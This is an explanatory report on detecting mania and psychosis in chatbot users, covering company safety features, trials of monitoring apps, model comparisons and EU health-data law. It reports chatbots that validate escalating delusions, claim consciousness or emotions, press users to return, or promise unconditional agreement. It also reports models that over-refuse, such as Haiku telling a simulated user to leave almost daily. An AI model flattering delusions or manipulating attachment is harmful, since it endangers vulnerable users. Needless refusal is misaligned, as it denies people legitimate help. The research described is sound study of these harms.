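| Training and instructions (ChatGPT, Claude) | Words | Mania, psychosis and other distress | The chatbot avoids reinforcing false beliefs and may suggest help |
| Router (ChatGPT) | Words | Acute distress | A different model answers |
| Trusted Contact (ChatGPT) | Words | Risk of suicide | Staff review the chat and may alert a chosen person |
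| Safety summaries (ChatGPT) | Words from earlier chats | Self-harm, harm to others | More cautious replies |
| Crisis classifier (Claude) | Words | Suicide, self-harm | A banner with helplines |
| Break reminders (ChatGPT) | Metadata | Long sessions | A suggestion to take a break |
| Age prediction (ChatGPT) | Both | Users under 18 | Limits on some content |

### Signs in the conversation

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, who wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts and rated the model's responses. It also revised its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, to cover possible signs of delusion or mania. ChatGPT therefore has to detect these signs itself while writing a reply.

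OpenAI says it uses the system behind its 0.07% estimate to measure how common signs of mania and psychosis are and how well ChatGPT handles them. It does not mention using the results to alert anyone or change how ChatGPT treats a particular user.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the router sends sensitive parts of an ongoing conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that OpenAI considers better at handling them. This may work better for frightened users than for elated ones, because a person in a manic episode who is happily planning three new companies may show no distress.

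Anthropic gives Claude similar guidance in its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to watch for signs of mania or psychosis that a person may not recognize, including signs that become clear only as a conversation develops. Claude should then share its concern openly and may suggest talking to a professional or someone the person trusts. Anthropic also tells Claude not to diagnose anyone or treat reasonable disagreement as a loss of contact with reality.

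Anthropic can also add a reminder to a user's message in long conversations. Its stated purpose is to help Claude keep following its instructions, so it guards against changes in the model rather than testing the user. Anthropic does not state how long a conversation must be to trigger it.

Claude has a separate crisis classifier, a small model that scans active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic designed it to flag fiction about these subjects too, and its written protocol also covers people asking how to help someone else. In each case, the user sees a banner with helplines. The classifier does not need to distinguish novelists from people at risk, because showing a novelist the banner does little harm.

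Trusted Contact is more intrusive, and OpenAI limits it to suicide risk. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that if automated monitoring finds a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact. Trained staff then review the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. If the staff agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way, but not any part of the conversation. A user who had barely slept for a week and believed they were on a secret mission would not trigger an alert unless they also seemed at risk of suicide.

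ChatGPT's new crisis feature works only after a contact accepts an invitation, so users need to set it up before a crisis. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. If OpenAI extended the feature to mania, people with bipolar disorder could set it up between episodes.

### Notes carried between conversations

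A warning sign can be spread over several conversations that each look harmless. For example, someone might write on Monday that they want to hurt a coworker, then ask on Thursday what time the coworker's office building closes. ChatGPT would have no reason to refuse the Thursday question if it had access only to that conversation.

OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026. These are short, factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, the note can help determine whether ChatGPT tries to calm the situation, withholds details or suggests a safer alternative. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time and does not use them for general personalization. Users can't turn them off by disabling memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* states that safety features may still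 use limited context from earlier conversations.

The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not mania or psychosis. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, and does not mention other mental health conditions.

OpenAI tested the update on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If ChatGPT had previously responded safely in half of the suicide and self-harm tests, a 39% improvement would raise that to about 70% if OpenAI meant a relative increase, or to 89% if it meant percentage points. OpenAI also trained the model to use context more carefully, so the notes may not account for the whole improvement.

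In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because the system carries information forward, so one mistake could affect several later conversations. For example, a note that mistook a line from a user's novel for the user's own intention would be highly relevant to safety but inaccurate.

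Similar notes could be useful for mania. A user might mention on Monday that they are sleeping three hours a night and feel wonderful, then ask on Thursday how to withdraw their retirement savings by the next morning. Either message could be innocent, but together they are more worrying. But the prodrome of a manic relapse often lasts weeks, so a note that expired after a few days could be gone before the episode began.

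According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory has excluded topics such as health by default since August 2026, though users can choose to include them. A remark about a health problem would therefore not normally carry over from one conversation to another. This gives users more control but also makes gradual changes harder to notice.

### Break reminders and age prediction

ChatGPT's break reminders are the simplest response to usage metadata. OpenAI says they may appear after extended use but gives no threshold. The reminders include no judgment about the user's health, so a false alarm does little harm. A reminder based only on session length could miss someone who chatted for twenty minutes every hour all night, if each visit counted as a new session.

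Age prediction is a closer precedent for detecting illness, because OpenAI uses it to infer something about the person. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four of its signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is typically active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that users discuss, so the system uses both conversation content and metadata. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal has.

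If OpenAI's system estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play and some other content. OpenAI also defaults to this more protective version when it is unsure of the user's age or has too little information, even though the user may be an adult who gave a correct date of birth.

OpenAI's age-detection system mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system also put adults in the version for teenagers. OpenAI acknowledges that the system is not perfect but has not given a rate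 for this error.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. Users can also object by email. Some adults in TechRadar's article were unhappy about having to give up more privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake.

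OpenAI's age prediction shows that a company is willing to change a chatbot's behavior partly because of when someone uses it. But age is much easier to predict than mania. A person's age changes slowly, so the system can learn from months of use. OpenAI can also check its age predictions against verified birth dates, but it has no diagnoses to check a mania detector against. And no document can prove that someone is not manic, so a wrongly flagged user would have no simple way to appeal.

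Minors are also far more common than users with mania. Suppose that 10% of users are under 18, and that the detector flags 88% of them and wrongly flags 10% of adults (an invented figure). Among 1,000 users, it would flag 88 minors and 90 adults, so about half of its flags would be right. If a mania detector had the same error rates and 0.07% of users were ill, only about 0.6% of its flags would be right.

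Anthropic, which requires users of Claude.ai to be adults, said in December 2025 that it was developing a classifier to detect subtle signs in conversation that a user might be underage. It did not mention using times of day or other metadata.

### How the companies test these systems

OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of these systems don't report sensitivity or specificity for mania or psychosis measured against clinical diagnosis. The companies' published tests mostly grade the chatbot's replies. For example, the mental health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) checks whether ChatGPT avoids forbidden content when a user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. The updated model passed 92.6% of the time, but the test doesn't measure what share of ill users the model recognized.

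Every conversation in that test contained signs of a problem, so the result can't show how often ChatGPT would raise concerns with people who are well. A model that treated every ambitious plan as a symptom could still pass. In roughly a quarter of cases, OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable. *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, which the company published in September 2026, covers a wider range of mental health conversations but again evaluates the replies.

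Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI using accounts set up as teenagers'. It found that the chatbots missed warning signs of several conditions, including mania and psychosis. This suggests that training a chatbot to look for signs does not ensure that it finds them. However, the testers were not patients, so the results do not show what share of real cases the chatbots would detect.

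Anthropic acknowledges that the industry is still developing clear standards and that wellbeing is particularly hard to evaluate. In 2026 it offered $5 million for independent research and asked applicants to test for excessive caution as well as harm. Such tests could identify a chatbot that flags mania too often. To measure sensitivity, researchers would still need conversations from people with known diagnoses and episode dates, as in the planned UCSF and Stanford study.

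### Monitoring the chatbot instead of the user

A company could avoid the problem of diagnosis by looking for risky behavior in the chatbot's replies. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested this approach at Microsoft. They chose eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming to have a human life history
- claiming to have a body
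- claiming to have emotions
- asking the user to stay or return to meet the chatbot's own needs
- presenting itself as better than human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

The first four are relevant to AI-associated psychosis because, as *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) points out, the delusions are often about the AI itself. A chatbot that claims to be conscious could strengthen these delusions.

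The researchers wrote prompts designed to provoke each behavior and collected 47,062 replies from several language models. Other models labeled the replies, and a majority vote of three attempts decided each label. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

The best detector worked in two steps. First, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple statistical model used these to calculate how likely each behavior was. They set the cutoff low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the tuning data. A large language model then checked only the replies that passed the cutoff, and the system raised a flag only if this second model agreed. On held-out replies labeled by humans, precision averaged 0.86 and recall averaged 0.76. The first step also reduced the more expensive language model's workload by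 73%.

Akpinar and colleagues then applied the detector to 6,237 chatbot replies to the group of people whose delusional conversations Moore's team had studied. It flagged 14.9% of the replies. The flags were clustered. After one reply contained a given behavior, the next was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to contain it. A company could find conversations in which the chatbot had gone wrong by looking for such clusters instead of reacting to single odd sentences.

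The clusters could form without one risky reply leading to another. Suppose a behavior appears in 5% of all replies, but only in a fifth of conversations, where it occurs at random in 25% of replies. The reply after a flagged one would then be five times as likely as average to be flagged, even though neither affected the other.

It is also unclear how often the detector would flag ordinary conversations. In a sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the paper reports that the two-step system flagged 1.5%, while the large model alone flagged 0.4%. The two-step system should not flag more, because it requires the large model to agree. The paper also reports that the two-step system flagged each of the eight behaviors in at most 0.2% of replies. Those rates could add up to 1.5% only if the behaviors almost never occurred together, which suggests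 that one of the figures is wrong.

Role-play also made these results hard to interpret. In conversations from Replika, a companion app, the large model flagged 26.7% of the chatbot's replies as claims to have a body. Most of these contained stage directions, such as a character taking someone's hand. The researchers had left role-play out of their training data and could not tell whether the flagged replies were real claims or misclassified fiction.

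Monitoring replies has an important advantage over monitoring users because a false alarm does not label anyone as ill. A company could rewrite a reply or retrain the model without telling the user anything. Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge individual users. They also advise companies to encrypt the results and delete them when no longer needed, since even a chatbot's replies can reveal what a user has said.

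The eight behaviors are a poor list for mania, however, because they do not include confirming a delusion or praising grandiose ideas, which was common in Moore's logs. A chatbot could tell someone that their stock market theory will save Europe without claiming to be conscious or promising to agree with them forever. The researchers did not intend the list to be complete, and a company could add these behaviors, but it would need to retest the detector.

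Nobody has yet shown that these flags predict harm to users. The study did not track users' mental health, so it can't show whether people who received more flagged replies became more ill. Monitoring replies would also miss people whose chatbot behaved well, such as someone in a manic episode who spent the night asking for help with spreadsheets and received only correct formulas.

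## Whether acting on a warning helps

Most evidence on whether acting on a warning helps comes from trials of phone apps in patients who already had a diagnosis and a clinic that could respond. These trials found few benefits and some possible harms.

### Trials in bipolar disorder

A research group in Copenhagen has run the longest series of trials. Patients used a phone app every day to record their mood, sleep, medication, alcohol use and personal warning signs. A study nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse. The first trial, MONARCA I, compared this system with ordinary phone use. *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability* reports that the researchers followed the trial's 78 patients for six months.

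Three more trials followed. MONARCA II tested a newer version of the system (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*). RADMIS enrolled patients who had just left the hospital (Faurholt-Jepsen, Tønning and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing the rate of psychiatric Re-ADMISsions in Bipolar Disorder using smartphones*). SmartBipolar tested whether feedback from clinicians adds anything to an app (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*).

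*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) combined the first three of these trials with trials of LiveWell, a self-management app in the United States, and MoodSwings, an online self-help program.

| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Length | Main result | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | Ordinary phone use | 6 months | No overall effect on symptoms | Fewer manic but more depressive symptoms in some subgroups |
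| MONARCA II | 129 | Standard treatment | 9 months | No effect on symptoms | Better quality of life, less stress; fewer manic but more depressive episodes |
| RADMIS | 98 | Standard treatment | 6 months | No fewer or shorter readmissions | Less stress and rumination; higher mania scores |
| SmartBipolar | 201 | The same app without clinical feedback; mood tracking alone | 6 months | No difference in mood instability | No difference in other self-reported outcomes |
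| LiveWell | 205 | Usual care | 4 months of monitoring | No overall effect on relapse | Fewer relapses in low-risk patients; less depression |
| MoodSwings | 304 | Online discussion forum | 12 months | Fewer depressive symptoms | Two versions tested |

Astill Wright and colleagues estimated that monitoring reduced mania symptoms by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.34 to an increase of 0.01. If the estimate is right, the average monitored patient had milder mania than about 56% of the comparison patients, where no effect would give 50%. For depression, the estimate was a reduction of 0.08, with an interval from a reduction of 0.31 to an increase of 0.15. (The paper gives a P value of .02 for this result, which would normally mean a significant effect. It doesn't fit the interval and probably measures how much the trials disagreed.)

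The researchers conclude that monitoring has no effect, but the data are also compatible with a modest benefit. If 20% of patients relapse within six months and a warning system could reduce this to 15%, a trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five trials in the analysis had 803 patients in total.

The possible harms are just as uncertain. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions* reports that monitoring in MONARCA I may have reduced manic symptoms but prolonged depressive ones. MONARCA II seemed to support this pattern, but in RADMIS the monitored patients scored 1.89 points higher on a clinical scale of manic symptoms and were no more depressed than the comparison group. Over half of the comparison group in RADMIS dropped out, against 22% of the monitored group. If the patients who dropped out were more often manic,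 this difference would make monitoring look worse than it was.

SmartBipolar comes closest to isolating the effect of a clinician's response. One group used an app with clinical feedback and exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a second had the same content without the feedback, and a third only tracked mood. The estimated difference in mood instability was zero. All three groups recorded their moods every day, so the trial can't show whether monitoring itself helps, but it found no sign that adding a clinician made the app more effective. The patients were already receiving specialist outpatient care, which may have left little room for improvement. Many chatbot users have no such care, so a warning could help them more, or it could achieve nothing because no clinician would act on it.

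*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* states in its introduction that remote monitoring has not yet significantly improved patient outcomes. This is fair for relapse and mania, but it omits the improvements in stress and quality of life that patients reported.

None of these trials tested an automated warning by itself. *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)* (Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned trial that comes closer. A phone system would give automated feedback about early warning signs, and the trial would measure how long patients stayed well. The team does not appear to have published results.

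### Trials in schizophrenia

*The EMPOWER blended digital intervention for relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues, 2022) tested a more complete warning system than most of the bipolar trials. It randomized eight community mental health services in Glasgow and Melbourne to the system or to usual care. All 73 patients had relapsed within the previous two years.

The app asked patients 22 questions a day and used the first four weeks of answers to set a baseline for each person. If later answers differed too much from that baseline, the app alerted clinicians, who aimed to respond by the next working day. Peer support workers also contacted patients about every two weeks.

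The researchers designed the trial only to find out whether a larger one was feasible, and it was too small to show whether EMPOWER prevented relapse. They had worried that constant monitoring might increase patients' fear of relapse, but after a year, fear was about half a standard deviation lower in the EMPOWER group than in usual care. However, only 32 of the 42 EMPOWER patients provided main outcomes at one year, compared with 30 of 31 in usual care. If the missing patients were the ones monitoring frightened most, the EMPOWER group's average fear would appear lower than it really was.

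This is a serious possibility, because Gumley and colleagues link the dropouts to the burden and adverse effects of self-monitoring. They recorded 13 app-related adverse events in 11 people, about a quarter of the group. One patient went into the hospital partly because they felt overwhelmed when the app was installed. Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed eight trials, and only one reported adverse effects, but the others may not have looked for them.

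The researchers also expected the alerts to lead patients and clinicians to make more decisions together, but found no evidence of this. Patients rarely shared their data with their keyworkers, and staff turnover was high. Getting clinicians to act differently had also been difficult in earlier trials of digital monitoring.

Acting too readily can also do harm. *Using EMPOWER in daily life* warns that staff may overreact to ordinary ups and downs, which can frighten patients into hiding their warning signs. If a chatbot gave out a helpline number every time a user mentioned staying up late, some users would probably stop mentioning it.

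Some evidence from outside these trials is more encouraging. Gumley and colleagues cite a 2013 review in which fewer patients relapsed when services taught them to recognize early warning signs, but its trials were of poor quality. *Relapse prevention through health technology program reduces hospitalization in schizophrenia* reports a benefit at ten US sites, but the researchers did not randomize patients, so the groups may have differed from the start. *The ILIA study* (2025) presents a plan for a randomized trial of phone and web monitoring at several centers.

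### Whether recognizing psychosis changes a chatbot's replies

A chatbot can respond immediately, which a clinic can't, but its reply may be poor. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, to 15 language models in late 2025. The messages came from an invented user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He first asked about online tracking, then gradually developed psychotic beliefs that involved the AI itself.

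Four psychology students rated every reply on a four-point scale. At stage 1, the model treated the beliefs as ordinary questions. At stage 3, it first suggested a mental health problem, and at stage 4, it held to that view. The researchers separately counted the days on which the model advised the user to step away from it or from chatbots in general.

| Model | First mental health framing | Stable framing | Days advising a step away |
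|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Day 6 | Day 9 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never | 0 |

The researchers describe four harmful patterns:

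- Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill too early and told him to leave.
- The GPT-5.1 models recognized the problem but presented themselves as the user's helper and never suggested a break from the chatbot.
- GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several older Claude models recognized it late, and most of them went back and forth.
- The four models in the last row of the table never recognized it and became more supportive as the user got worse.

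Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 fit none of these patterns, because they recognized the problem early and kept to that view.

Recognition changed the replies. At stage 1, the models mostly supplied information about the user's suspicions, but by stage 4 they had almost stopped doing this and made recommendations instead. The scale itself creates part of this link, because a reply must offer a clinical interpretation to count as stage 4. Differences between models at the same stage are better evidence. GPT-5.1 Instant held a stable clinical view on ten days but never advised a break on any of them, so improving a model's ability to recognize psychosis would not alone ensure any particular response.

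The study can't show which of these responses is best. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so he got worse whatever the model wrote. Each model was tested in only one conversation, and the companies have since released newer models. The study also had no healthy user for comparison. On day 3, when Claude Haiku 4.5 first advised a break, the user had slept badly, worried about being watched through his devices and asked whether companies could subtly influence people's habits. A well person might write the same after reading a news story. Haiku's early recognition may therefore reflect a low threshold more than good judgment. Haiku also may not belong in a separate category from Sonnet 4.5, which advised a break four days later and offered almost as little emotional support.

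Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did include healthy users in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They had a language model play users with five kinds of vulnerability, including psychosis and mania, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and scored concerning behavior from 1 to 10. Scores for psychosis and mania were the highest and rose fastest as conversations went on. Intervening early in the escalation reduced the risk. The simulated users were instructed to provoke bad replies, so the scores probably overstate how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

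Chatbots behaved better with the healthy users, who made the same kinds of requests, so the concerning replies depended on the user's vulnerability. The comparison doesn't show whether the safest chatbots were also useful to healthy people, because a chatbot might get an excellent safety score by refusing to discuss anything ambitious.

### Disagreement about what a good reply is

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to people with psychosis. Two human raters applied the criteria to 64 replies and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. The best AI judge agreed with the human consensus almost as well, at 0.75, so companies could use it to grade many replies.

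The criteria are more debatable. A reply fails if it validates or adds to a delusion, but also if it challenges or questions one. It fails if it describes the user's beliefs as symptoms or doesn't suggest professional help. Even practical advice counts against it, because nobody has shown that language models can give safe advice to people with psychosis.

Some of the replies that Sterna and colleagues rated most highly would be unsafe by these criteria. If a chatbot tells a user that his belief about being watched may be a symptom of psychosis and that he should see a doctor, it frames the belief clearly in clinical terms but also labels it. Clinicians have good reasons for both positions. Naming the problem may persuade someone to get help, but a person who feels judged may look for further proof of the delusion. High agreement between raters shows that they understood the criteria the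 same way, but it doesn't show that replies meeting those criteria help patients get better.

### Possible responses, from mildest to strongest

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, recommend break prompts, sleep reminders and a quick route to human support, but did not test them. The table lists a wider range of responses, with benefits and harms that are plausible guesses rather than trial results.

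| Response | Likely benefit | Harm if the user is well | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree less readily with grand or paranoid claims | Less reinforcement of a delusion | Discourages a good idea or dismisses a true complaint | Whether real users' beliefs weaken over several weeks |
| Ask about sleep | Helps to tell mania from a late night | Mild intrusion, irritating if repeated | Comparison of answers with clinical interviews |
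| Suggest a break | May protect sleep | Interrupts work | A randomized test that measures sleep |
| Offer resources | Gives a route to care | The user may feel labeled | How many people reach care who otherwise wouldn't |
| Limit features | Ends an all-night session or a harmful role-play | Loss of a tool the user needs | Effects on symptoms and on use of other chatbots |
| Ask a human to review | May correct the software's mistakes | A stranger reads private messages | Reviewers' accuracy against diagnoses |
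| Notify a chosen contact | Involves someone who can visit | Embarrassment, conflict, loss of trust | A trial in enrolled patients that also counts harms |

Under the threshold rule explained earlier, the more a step would harm well users, the higher the probability of illness must be to justify it. Any ranking of steps by harm is only approximate, because the harm depends on the person. Astill Wright and colleagues name people whose mood disorder includes paranoia as one group that monitoring might harm. For someone who already believes a company is watching them, an unexpected message about their late nights could be worse than a limit on session length that applies to everyone.

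Asking about sleep has an advantage over the other mild responses because it also produces information. A break is harder to evaluate because its effect depends on why the person is awake. If chatting is keeping them awake, a break could help them sleep, but if mania is the cause, they may close the app and continue in a notebook. A trial would therefore need to measure sleep as well as time spent with the chatbot.

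The two strongest responses resemble EMPOWER but lack some of what made its alerts usable. EMPOWER's clinicians knew the patient's diagnosis, had a baseline from daily questions and could refer the patient to a local service, whereas a company's reviewer would usually have only the conversation. Notifying a contact also raises questions of consent, even when the user chose the contact.

### A user who writes through three nights

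Suppose a user writes to a chatbot until 5 a.m. three nights in a row about a pattern in medieval tax records that they believe overturns the accepted history of a famine. On the third night, they ask the chatbot to write an email announcing the discovery to 40 professors and several newspapers. The user may be manic, or they may be a history student rushing to finish a thesis.

A good reply could begin with the evidence by explaining what seems new, pointing out the weakest step and suggesting a check against records from another county. This would help the student find any mistake before an examiner does, and it would avoid telling a person in a manic episode that they have made history. It also leaves open the possibility that the discovery is real. The chatbot should not claim certainty either way or suggest that the discovery matters more than the user has said.

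The chatbot could then offer to draft the email and suggest showing it to one knowledgeable person before sending it to everyone. Waiting until morning would do the student almost no harm and might spare a manic user public embarrassment. Waiting would be bad advice for a thesis due at 9 a.m., so the chatbot should help with the deadline and urge caution only about steps that are hard to undo, such as mass emails, large purchases or quitting a job.

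The chatbot could also ask, "You've been at this for three nights. How much have you slept, and how do you feel?" The answer might help distinguish a student who feels terrible and plans to sleep on Friday from someone with mania who slept for two hours and says they have never felt better.

An invented example shows how much this question could add. Suppose that 1 in 200 users with this writing pattern is manic, and that half of the manic users but only 1% of the others would say they feel wonderful on almost no sleep. That answer would raise the odds of mania 50-fold, and its probability from 0.5% to about 20%. The chatbot would then have a good reason to mention that needing much less sleep can be a sign of mania, ask whether this has happened before, and suggest that the user contact a doctor or someone they trust that day. It should raise mania as a possibility and not a diagnosis, because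 most users who gave that answer would not be manic.

If 80% of well users and 20% of manic users would say they were exhausted, that answer would lower the probability of mania to about 0.13%. The chatbot could save a summary of the work, suggest sleep and go back to helping with the footnotes.

Several replies would suit only one of the two people. Enthusiastic praise might please the student but could worsen a manic episode. Refusing to continue could leave the student without a degree, even though it might slow a manic user down. Alerting a relative based on the writing pattern alone would be wrong 199 times out of 200. A user with a real deadline can also be manic, like the Danish man who became manic after he began using ChatGPT for his thesis.

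Even replies that seem to suit both a historian and someone with a delusion conflict with some clinical advice. The criteria used by Reese and colleagues would class a reply as unsafe if it questioned a delusional discovery or gave advice on checking it. But a chatbot that did neither would be little use to a historian. Asking how anyone could test the claim may be a reasonable compromise, because it treats the user as a scholar and doesn't dispute their state of mind. Researchers would need to test this approach with people who have had manic or psychotic episodes.

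### Whether safe replies should be the default

If the same replies are best for users who are ill and users who are not, a company could give them to everyone instead of trying to detect who is ill. This would avoid false alarms and building health profiles, and it would help people whom a detector missed. Some evidence suggests this is possible. In tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behavior, close to the minimum of 1, without any usage metadata. Its score rose to 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 played the user and judged the replies, which was still lower than any other chatbot's score in the main test.

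The argument is convincing for the mildest response, because well users also benefit when a chatbot doesn't exaggerate the importance of their ideas. It is less convincing for a question or warning that takes up everyone's time. If 0.07% of users are ill, there are about 1,430 well users for each ill one, so a five-second question about sleep would take up about two hours of well users' time for every ill person it reached. That might be worthwhile if the question prevented even a small share of episodes, but the trials of much more intensive monitoring give little reason to assume it would.

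Stronger defaults would burden users more, especially novelists, religious believers and people with genuine complaints about surveillance, who would encounter the caution far more often than people who ask for recipes. A journalist researching data brokers might be told to stop talking to the chatbot, as Claude Haiku 4.5 told the simulated user on 28 of 30 days. The ban on practical advice makes sense for someone known to be psychotic, but applying it to all users would remove much of the reason to use a chatbot.

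Safe defaults still require judgment within a conversation. A chatbot that asks about sleep only after someone mentions three nights of work is responding to a sign of possible illness, but it doesn't need a score that follows the user from one conversation to the next. To find out whether such a score adds anything, researchers could randomly assign consenting people with bipolar disorder to a chatbot with safe defaults alone or to the same chatbot with added monitoring that compares each person's use with their own baseline. Clinicians who didn't know which version each person had could then count the episodes. The researchers would also need to test the safe defaults on ordinary users, measuring how often the chatbot interrupted them unnecessarily and whether they finished their work.

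## Privacy and the law on inferred health data

A system that compares people's chatbot use with their own past use needs a record of each user's likely mental state, which safe default replies do not require. This record is new information, even if a program calculates it only from timestamps. Messages sent at 2:40 and 6:10 a.m. could have many explanations, but a database field that reads "mania risk: 0.82" is a claim about the user's mind that the user never made and may not know about.

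Across a whole user base, most high scores would be false alarms. Anyone who obtained a list of flagged users could mistake it for a list of people with mania, and those wrongly flagged would find it hard to prove they don't have it.

### Where a score could go

Staff could see a user's risk score while reviewing conversations or fixing the software. Advertisers are a more serious worry, because overspending is a symptom of mania and a high score could identify people who are unusually easy to sell to. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online therapy company, of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

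In a custody dispute, one parent could ask a court to order the company to hand over the other's risk scores. A promise to delete the scores would protect users only partly. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order covered new chats until that September. Police could obtain scores with a warrant. US law also lets a company disclose records voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

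US health insurers generally can't charge people more for being ill, but life and disability insurers can often consider psychiatric history. Data thieves could also extort users directly. In 2020, patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, received individual ransom demands after hackers stole its records.

The chatbot's replies could also reveal that a user had been scored as at risk. If it suddenly started asking about sleep whenever the user mentioned money, a spouse who shared the account might guess that it was checking for signs of mania.

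### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. Health data includes information about mental health, and the EU's highest court has interpreted the term broadly.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. The court ruled that customers' names, addresses and orders were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription, because someone could deduce a person's state of health from them. The deduction did not have to be certain. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes earlier rulings with similar reasoning, including one on the browsing data that Meta collects. There, the court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not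 the inferred information is correct, which matters for a detector that is usually wrong.

A psychosis score is almost certainly health data. It is less clear whether timestamps alone are. They can reveal lost sleep, but if that were enough, the logs of nearly every online service would be health data too. The provider of a detector could not rely on this uncertainty, because the detector's output concerns health regardless of what data it uses.

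The EU considered narrowing its rule on sensitive data. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* describes a draft that would have protected only information that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait, such as an explicit statement by the user. An inferred mania score would probably have lost its protection. The European Commission dropped the change in November 2025 (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The wider reform was still under negotiation in late 2026. EU governments want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

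Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions to the prohibition, of which four might seem to fit:

- **Explicit consent** would allow a provider to monitor people who enroll.
- **Vital interests** sounds suited to emergencies, but *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* limits it to people who are physically or legally incapable of consenting. Someone in severe psychosis might qualify, but to find that person the provider would have to screen everyone else, including people it could have asked.
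- **Health care** generally requires a professional bound by secrecy, which a chatbot company normally doesn't have.
- **Substantial public interest** requires a basis in EU or national law. The UK, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a safeguarding rule of this kind. For adults, it applies only if there is already reasonable cause to suspect that the person needs care, so it doesn't fit general screening either.

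For most providers, explicit consent is the only remaining option, so EU law makes it much easier to monitor volunteers than a whole user base.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

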